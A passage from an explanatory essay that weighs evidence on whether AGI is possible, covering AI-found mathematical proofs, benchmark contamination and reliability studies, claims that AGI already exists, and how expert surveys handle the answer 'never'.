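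The results also pose a difficulty for the argument from intractability. Deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is an NP-hard problem, so no known method does it quickly for every statement. Claude nevertheless found proofs of particular statements that people care about, much as AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins. These proofs do not contradict van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, which concerns arbitrary patterns. They do weaken the forecast that the AI systems of the next few decades will be "decoys" that fail rigorous testing, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, however convincing it looks.

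VP ≠ VNP is closely related to the assumption behind their theorem, which is roughly that P ≠ NP, or that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reacted by saying that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. If an AI system found such a proof, it would confirm the assumption, but it wouldn't answer Guerzhoy's objection that the theorem isn't about human behaviour.

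The proofs weaken Landgrebe and Smith's argument the least. In their terms, mathematics isn't a complex system, because it has fixed rules and doesn't change while someone is studying it, so they can accept the proofs without giving up their main claim. However, they also predicted that machines would be unable to handle text sequences absent from their training material, and no training set contained a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

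Forecasters most need to know how far the skill extends beyond mathematics. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers the opposite possibility, that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Software can check millions of attempted proofs, but nobody can judge a million weddings. If AGI is impossible because machines can't learn work that is hard to judge, November's proofs were almost as likely as they would be if AGI is possible.

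AI research falls between the two. Many of its results are easy to test, such as whether a new training method lowers the error. On 24 November OpenAI released nine more papers, and Root.cz reports that one of them settles how fast anyone can multiply large matrices, which takes up most of the computation in modern AI. The time needed grows as the 2.25th power of the matrix's width, though the gain may appear only for impractically large matrices. The choice of research questions is harder to judge than the answers. If AI took over more of the research, that would bear most on the fear that AGI is too difficult to find, because the search would take less effort. It would be weaker evidence about running costs or physical limits.

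For a rough estimate, we can continue the example from the section on the human brain, which left 0.4 points on barriers in physics, mathematics or digital computing, 8 points on cost and difficulty, and 88 points on AGI being possible. Suppose that proofs like these had a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 if no program can match human thought, 4% if AGI is too costly or difficult, and 5% if it is possible. Multiplying the points by these chances gives 0.004, 0.32 and 4.4. The chance that AGI is impossible falls from about 9% to 7%, and nearly all of that chance still comes from cost and difficulty. The chances of the proofs arriving are guesses, but the drop would be similarly modest for any guesses that make the proofs nearly as likely if AGI is too difficult as if it is possible.

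### Inflated scores and unreliable answers

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the scores AI companies publish exaggerate what models can do. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must solve real problems from public software projects, and each project's own tests check the result. Since the projects are public, a model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026, after finding that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that isn't public, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with more than 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith add that the newer problems are longer and harder, so exposure to the answers explains only part of the gap.

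OpenAI's audit also found flaws with the opposite effect, which make a model look worse than it is. Its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and 59% had flawed tests or descriptions, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

Benchmarks outside software have similar problems. One study that Landgrebe and Smith cite found that some commercial models could guess the wording of *wrong* options that researchers had hidden in multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting such contamination is consistently reliable. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

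A score that a model could have obtained from memory is about as likely whether AGI is possible or not, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A forecaster who lowered the weight on impossibility because of such a score should restore the earlier weight, but has no reason to raise it further. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the audits weaken the case for general intelligence in current models but are not evidence that it is impossible. Contamination also can't explain how a model solved a problem that nobody had solved before.

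ARC-AGI-3 is the closest test to what Landgrebe and Smith ask for. It puts a model into a small game-like world it has never seen, where it must work out the goal without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that this result came from a setup that let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which discards that reasoning so that every company's model is tested the same way.

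The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score seems more relevant to whether people can build AGI, because engineers are free to give a machine a memory and people use their own when they play. However, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, doesn't regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

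Better evidence for the sceptics comes from very easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts, grouped into families of four similar ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try, their average fell to 85.8%. One of the cheaper, faster models scored 18.6% on that measure.

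Small error rates compound quickly. A machine that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61%. For someone handing over a job with hundreds of steps, the error rate matters much more than the machine's best performance.

The exam makes models look worse at easy questions than they usually are, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. People miscount mugs too, and AGI only has to be as reliable as they are. The weakness is also shrinking. Google's announcement, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026), reports significant progress on the exam over six months.

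We would expect to see unreliable machines on the way to AGI, so their existence in 2026 is barely evidence for or against its possibility. But if consistency scores stopped rising for ten years while models kept solving harder problems, it would start to look as if something in the method prevented reliability.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with vision than with text. This matters for robots because they need dependable sight. Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is comparatively easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. His explanation was that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought had evolved over a very short time.

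Bouchard raises a similar point about data. Language models had unusual luck, because the internet contains vast amounts of text to imitate. No comparable data exists for a factory worker's use of an obscure tool, or for psychotherapy sessions, which are private. Bouchard also argues that models can't learn from video in the way they learn from text.

Self-driving cars show that AI systems can operate among drivers and pedestrians whose behaviour nobody can model exactly. They carry passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities. A sceptic can answer that the cars stay in areas their makers have mapped in detail, and that remote workers help them when they get stuck.

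Robotics also matters more under some definitions of AGI than others. Davidson's definition covers only cognitive tasks, so a machine that could do all office work but couldn't make a bed would satisfy it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AGI to do nearly all valuable work, so by their definition a lasting failure in robotics would mean that AGI never arrives.

### Can a sceptic ignore the record?

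Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine will ever achieve AGI, a thesis they call "modal and universal". They conclude that a system's failure on a particular benchmark in 2026 can't confirm it. By the same reasoning, a system's success on one can't refute it, and a sceptic could argue that only AGI itself would test the claim.

This position is consistent, but it also rules out using AI failures as evidence that AGI is impossible. If a milestone doesn't test that claim, it must be equally likely whether or not AGI is possible. If it has a 40% chance of happening in both cases, it has a 60% chance of *not* happening in both cases, so failure is no more informative than success. A sceptic who says an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't count as evidence must therefore say the same of the miscounted mugs. The only remaining support for the claim is the theoretical argument and the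 growing number of years without AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith take a somewhat different position. They predict that machines will fail on unfamiliar material, so the record of AI systems could show that they are wrong. Without that prediction, the record could not support them either.

Sceptics who retreat to the untestable version after a surprise also have to lower their overall probability that AGI is impossible. Suppose a forecaster puts 10% on impossibility, split equally between two versions. In the strict version, the barrier to AGI also blocks original research, and a machine has a 1% chance of producing a great proof. In the loose version, the barrier blocks only the final step to AGI, and the chance of the proof is 50%, the same as if AGI is possible. If the proof arrives, the 5 points on the strict version shrink to 0.05, the 5 on the loose version to 2.5, and the 90 on "possible"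 to 45. The probability of impossibility is then 2.55/47.55, or 5.4%, almost all of it on the loose version.

Further milestones of this kind can't reduce that remainder much. But the forecaster can't move all 10 points to the loose version either, because it held only 5 before the surprise. Sceptics who adopt the loose version afterwards have to ask how probable they would have thought it when they were still saying that machines would never do original mathematics.

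The loose version of the impossibility claim is also the least useful, because if machines did everything except a last few tasks, most of the consequences that make people care about AGI would already have arrived.

### Does AGI already exist?

Some people think AGI already exists, which would settle whether it is possible. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February comment in *Nature*. They judge machines as people judge each other, by accumulating evidence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

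Chen and colleagues argue that leading models have reached the two lower levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require exceeding human abilities. An extract in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* gives part of their evidence, a 2025 Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

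Business leaders have used looser standards. In March 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had been achieved. He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman's question about an AI able to start, grow and run a billion-dollar company, according to Financial Express' *NVIDIA boss Jensen Huang proclaims humans have already 'achieved AGI'*. Huang had in mind something like an app that becomes a sudden hit and then fades, and he put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero. The investor Marc Andreessen said on another podcast that the latest models were "as smart as a person", according to TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (2026).

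OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimated in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that AI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. In September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he said he thought "we're there". Huang again announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test in September, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

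OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra's results in September fell short of that. It scored 59% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of realistic office tasks, and 41% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step workflows.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, replied to the *Nature* comment. In the longer version of the reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. By that standard, success on well-known tasks isn't enough, even if some are hard. Yann LeCun denies that current language models are intelligent, because he thinks real intelligence is shown by solving new problems without training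 for them.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind believes AGI is possible and close but has not yet arrived. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that in February he said AI systems still lacked consistency, long-term planning, and the ability to keep learning after release. He expected AGI in five to eight years. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports that by October he had cut this to two or three. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test", which gives a machine only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and asks it to arrive at Einstein's 1905 discoveries by itself. Most people would fail it, so it is much stricter than Chen and colleagues' standard.

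The two sides may be using different standards for AGI. *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Hassabis's colleague Oriol Vinyals would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. Now he wants to see a machine learn from experience and make real breakthroughs before he uses the term.

If a machine already meets a definition of AGI, the probability that AGI is impossible under that definition is zero, and the probability that it has arrived is 100% for every year from now on. Any remaining doubt is about whether the machine really meets the definition. A forecaster who is 30% sure that it does, and who would put 10% on impossibility if it does not, should put 70% × 10% = 7% on impossibility overall.

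That zero applies to only one definition. Someone can agree with Chen and colleagues that today's models are generally intelligent and still put 10% on AGI being impossible in Davidson's sense, which includes a limit on cost. But the two probabilities aren't fully independent. Anyone who accepts that a program already has the general intelligence of an ordinary person can't also hold that no program could, so their 10% has to come from doubts about cost, reliability or the last few tasks.

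## What experts say when "never" is an option

Surveys of AI experts usually ask when human-level machines will arrive, and few let respondents answer "never". Those few are the most direct evidence of how likely specialists think it is that AGI will never arrive. Other surveys discard that answer or don't offer it, which makes their long-range forecasts look more certain than the respondents are.

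### A box marked "never"

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take part in a poll in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies, which they report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is an easier target than Davidson's AGI, because it leaves out some professions and sets no limit on cost.

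Each person gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, choosing any year up to 5000 or "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Two people chose "never" for the 10% chance, seven for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance. Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so "never" should reflect doubts about the technology rather than fear of war.

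The ticks show roughly how likely each person thought it was that HLMI would never arrive. Someone who thinks the chance of HLMI will never reach 90% must think there is more than a 10% chance that it never arrives. If people answered consistently, anyone who ticked "never" for a 10% chance also ticked it for 50% and 90%, and the replies divide as follows.

| "Never" ticked for | People | Weight on "never" |
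|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% and 90% | 2 | 90% to 100% |
| 50% and 90% | 5 | 50% to 90% |
| 90% only | 21 | 10% to 50% |
| Nothing | 142 | 0% to 10% |

If everyone is at the bottom of their range, the average probability of "never" is (2 × 90 + 5 × 50 + 21 × 10) / 170, or about 4%. If everyone is at the top, it is about 18%. Most of the gap comes from the 142 people who ticked nothing, because a blank answer could come from someone who was certain of HLMI or someone who put 9% on "never". The typical respondent's view is less uncertain, since more than four in five put 10% or less on "never".

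Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. They had to for the means, because "never" is not a number. Suppose five people answer 2030, 2040, 2050, 2100 and "never". Leaving out the last answer gives a mean of 2055, and replacing it with 5000 gives 2644. The medians could have included "never", because a median needs only an order and "never" comes after every year. In this example the median is 2050, and finding it doesn't require choosing a number for "never".

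If the "never" answers were counted as later than any year, the median year for a 90% chance would be later than the published 2075, because the middle of all 170 replies falls about 60% of the way through the 142 that named a year, ordered from earliest to latest. The median for a 50% chance would hardly move from 2040, because only seven people ticked "never" for it.

When asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". If they had all meant that HLMI is impossible, about 30 people should also have ticked "never" for even a 10% chance of it, but only two did. Perhaps some meant that no single method would be enough. Whatever the reason, quoting the 17.8% as the share of experts who think HLMI is impossible ignores what the same people said about dates.

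The sample was also unusual. Müller and Bostrom drew it from four groups:

| Group | Replies | Invited |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 | 111 |
| A conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 88 |
| The Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | about 250 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 100 |

People who had chosen to attend a conference on AGI sent 42% of the replies. Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and said, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen people who hadn't replied, and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the majority who hadn't replied expected HLMI later, but three answers are too few to show whether they did.

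The result could change if even a small share of the people who didn't reply agreed with Dreyfus. Suppose that one in ten of those 379 people was certain that HLMI is impossible, and that the rest would have answered like the people who did reply. An average weight of 11% on "never", the middle of the range, would then rise to 17%.

### Curves that have to reach 100%

The largest survey of AI researchers did not offer "never" as an answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave two years earlier. It defines HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and 50% by 2047. As in the earlier poll, respondents were asked to assume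 that science would continue without major disruption.

Grace and colleagues combined many people's answers into one forecast. They asked half of the people for the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half for the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

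A gamma distribution is a standard curve for waiting times. Whatever its shape and scale, its cumulative probability climbs from 0% to 100%, so fitting one to a person's answers assumes that the person is certain HLMI will arrive eventually. An average of such curves also reaches 100%. The far end of the published forecast is therefore not evidence that experts consider HLMI inevitable, because the method assumes that they do.

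Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" where the form asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100 million years, which preserves the belief in the data, but the gamma curve then loses it. Suppose someone answers 10 years for a 10% chance, 30 years for a 50% chance and "never" for a 90% chance. This person puts more than a 10% chance on "never", but the gamma curve that passes through the first two answers reaches 90% after about 68 years and is indistinguishable from 100% long before 100 million.

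*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found the same weakness in answers without "never". A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. When the curve fits a respondent's three answers badly, Grace and colleagues' method tends to match two and miss the 10% or the 90% answer by a long way. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

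Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed. One reason may be that hardly anyone typed "never". Adamczewski reports that the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. With 875 people in the group, each "never" adds about 114,000 years to the mean, so about four people must have typed it. The mean for a 50% chance was 1,310 years, which is too low for anyone to have typed "never" for that question.

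That is 0.5% of respondents, compared with 16.5% who ticked "never" for a 90% chance in the earlier poll. Researchers may have become more confident in the decade between the polls, and the samples differed, but ticking a box is also much easier than typing a word into a space meant for a number. Grace and colleagues excluded 568 incomplete answers across all the survey's milestones. Some of these may have come from people who left the 90% space blank because no year seemed right, so the 0.5% is a minimum.

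The other half of the respondents couldn't express a belief in "never", because their questions went no further than 40 years ahead. The same problem affected a separate question about "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. At least 15% of those asked for probabilities gave it no chance within 50 years. Some presumably thought it would take centuries and others that it would never happen, but both groups gave the same answer.

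In the combined forecast, these sceptics count as believers in a very late date. Adamczewski calculates that the average of the gamma curves doesn't reach an 80% chance of full automation until 2843. The median curve, with the answers about HLMI and full automation pooled, reaches 80% in 2103. The median depends on how many sceptics there are, but not on how extreme they are. Adamczewski has little confidence that either method is better.

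Both problems would disappear if surveys asked separately how likely HLMI is ever to be feasible and when it would be feasible if it ever is. The first answer would also show how much probability experts put on "never", and multiplying the two answers would give the overall chance that HLMI is feasible by a given date.

### How much the wording matters

The experts surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers are 69 years apart. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues undisrupted. The people asked about occupations also first had to consider several, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name one that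 machines would be among the last to take over.

Changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the median date slightly further than a 37.5% chance of impossibility would. The HLMI forecast reaches 80% in about 2110. A 37.5% chance of impossibility would lower that to 50%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%, and so delay the median to about 2110.

Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. People who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues assigned respondents to the two versions at random, so the gap can't come from a difference in who answered.

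In an older poll, the share of people answering "never" depended heavily on what they thought would never happen. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, the organisers put these questions to the audience on the same day, as Müller and Bostrom report:

| What the audience was asked to date | Answers | "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| Machines simulating learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 41% |
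| Understanding the brain's basic mental steps well enough to simulate human thought | 89 | 21% |
| Understanding the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 110 | 14% |

The 41% is the highest share of "never" in any of these polls, but it is a poor guide to expert opinion. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports two objections by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, that many voters were probably college students and that some may have thought "every aspect of human intelligence" included consciousness. Someone can believe that no machine will ever be conscious and still expect machines to do every job.

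Definitions have a similar effect on skilled forecasters. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. In a follow-up survey they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world as much. That definition is closer to Davidson's, so the 50% figure is far too high as an estimate for his AGI. The remaining 87% is also far too high as the probability of "never", because it includes the chance that AGI arrives after 2070.

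Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which members of the public estimated the existential risk from AI. People who saw examples of the odds of rare events gave answers almost a million times lower than people who didn't. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on the probability that AGI is impossible, but an expert who says 5% might say one in 10,000 after seeing a list of unlikely events.

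### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The survey result that sceptics now quote most often is about current methods, not whether AGI is possible. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of the field. In an accompanying survey of 475 people, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of the participants came from universities and 53% from North America.

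The 76% would include someone who gives current approaches a 10% chance, some later method an 85% chance and "never" 5%. It would also include someone who is certain that AGI is impossible. The question is about the limits of one family of methods, so the answers mainly affect forecasts of when AGI would arrive if it is possible. They have little bearing on the chance that it is impossible, unless the respondents also believe that researchers will find no other method.

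The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to asking separately whether AGI will arrive and when. It asked its panel for the chance of AGI before 2100, and then for a date if that happens. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. But because the question stops at 2100, the answers don't distinguish AGI arriving later from AGI never arriving. A question with no deadline would avoid this problem. The institute's definition of AGI also varies within a single page, where the main text sets the bar at a 90th-percentile professional and a footnote sets it at the best human.

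An earlier question to the same panel drew sharper criticism. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match. It then reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the expected share of the panel choosing a scenario is different from the scenario's probability. If a forecaster is sure that 77 of 100 panellists will choose "slow" and 23 "rapid", the expected share for "rapid" is 23%, but the chance that it will be the most popular choice is zero. The Institute later corrected its wording.

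The same critic complained that even the "slow" scenario was extremely ambitious. Respondents who expected less progress still had to choose one of the three scenarios, so they appeared to expect impressive machines by 2030. Leaving out "never" distorts surveys about the distant future in the same way.

On Metaculus, a forecasting website where thousands of people post predictions, a question about a date can let forecasters put some of their probability beyond the last date on the scale. That probability still combines a machine that arrives a year after the scale ends with one that never arrives, and the headline median doesn't show even this combined figure. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), the site's forecasters in February 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The scorecard doesn't give the probability beyond the end of the scale.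 It also reports that the 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance by 2040, which matches neither of the dates that Grace and colleagues published.

Forecasters also have little incentive to judge the chance of "never" accurately. Someone who predicts AGI by 2033 will find out within seven years whether the prediction was right. A prediction that AGI will never arrive can't be confirmed, and a forecast of "after 2100" can't be confirmed during the careers of most people making it.

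Other recent surveys attract people who already expect AGI soon. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its previous survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Anyone could take part, so the people most interested in fast progress were the most likely to answer. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a 2026 survey of people who run organisations concerned with catastrophic risks, argued that people who expect AGI soon have more reason to choose that work.

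The accuracy of short-range forecasts doesn't show which group to trust. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. A year of results is therefore too little to tell whether 2030, 2045 or "never" is the best forecast.

### What expert agreement can justify

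In the poll that included a "never" option, 84% of respondents gave "never" a probability of 10% or less, which suggests that most experts consider AGI feasible. Davidson relied on this agreement when he assigned a small probability to AGI being impossible. The agreement should count for less if experts would have reached it even in a world where AGI is impossible.

AI researchers are more likely than others to think AGI is possible, because people who think a goal is hopeless rarely spend their careers on it. The 2023 survey avoids the worst of this bias. Its invitations mentioned only the future of AI progress, participants were paid $50, and just 7.6% of them had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. But that also means most had no special knowledge of whether HLMI is possible. An expert in training image classifiers has probably heard the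 same argument as everyone else, that the human brain shows it can be done, so agreement among the 2,778 respondents is much weaker evidence than 2,778 independent judgments would be.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that most AI researchers would think AGI feasible if it is possible, and an 80% chance that they would if it isn't. Learning that most do think so would then lower the probability that AGI is impossible only from 7% to 6%.

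Even this small reduction may count the same evidence twice. The rough 7% in the previous section started from the 12% of goals in the Japanese surveys that seem to have stayed blocked by technical difficulty. Those goals were on the list because experts were confident in them, so the 12% already describes how often goals that experts consider feasible turn out to be out of reach.

Experts' near-term forecasts suggest that they aren't biased towards optimism about AI. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude three years after they answered. The proof came close to that milestone but didn't strictly meet it, because the survey question ruled out further human input and Alpöge guided part of the work. In spring 2026, the median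 expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a benchmark on which AI reached the panel's median forecast for 2030 soon after that survey ended.

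People who underestimate what AI will do next year may also overestimate the barriers to AGI, so their doubts that AGI is possible deserve slightly less weight. But their errors were about speed, and AI could advance faster than anyone expected and still never reach AGI.
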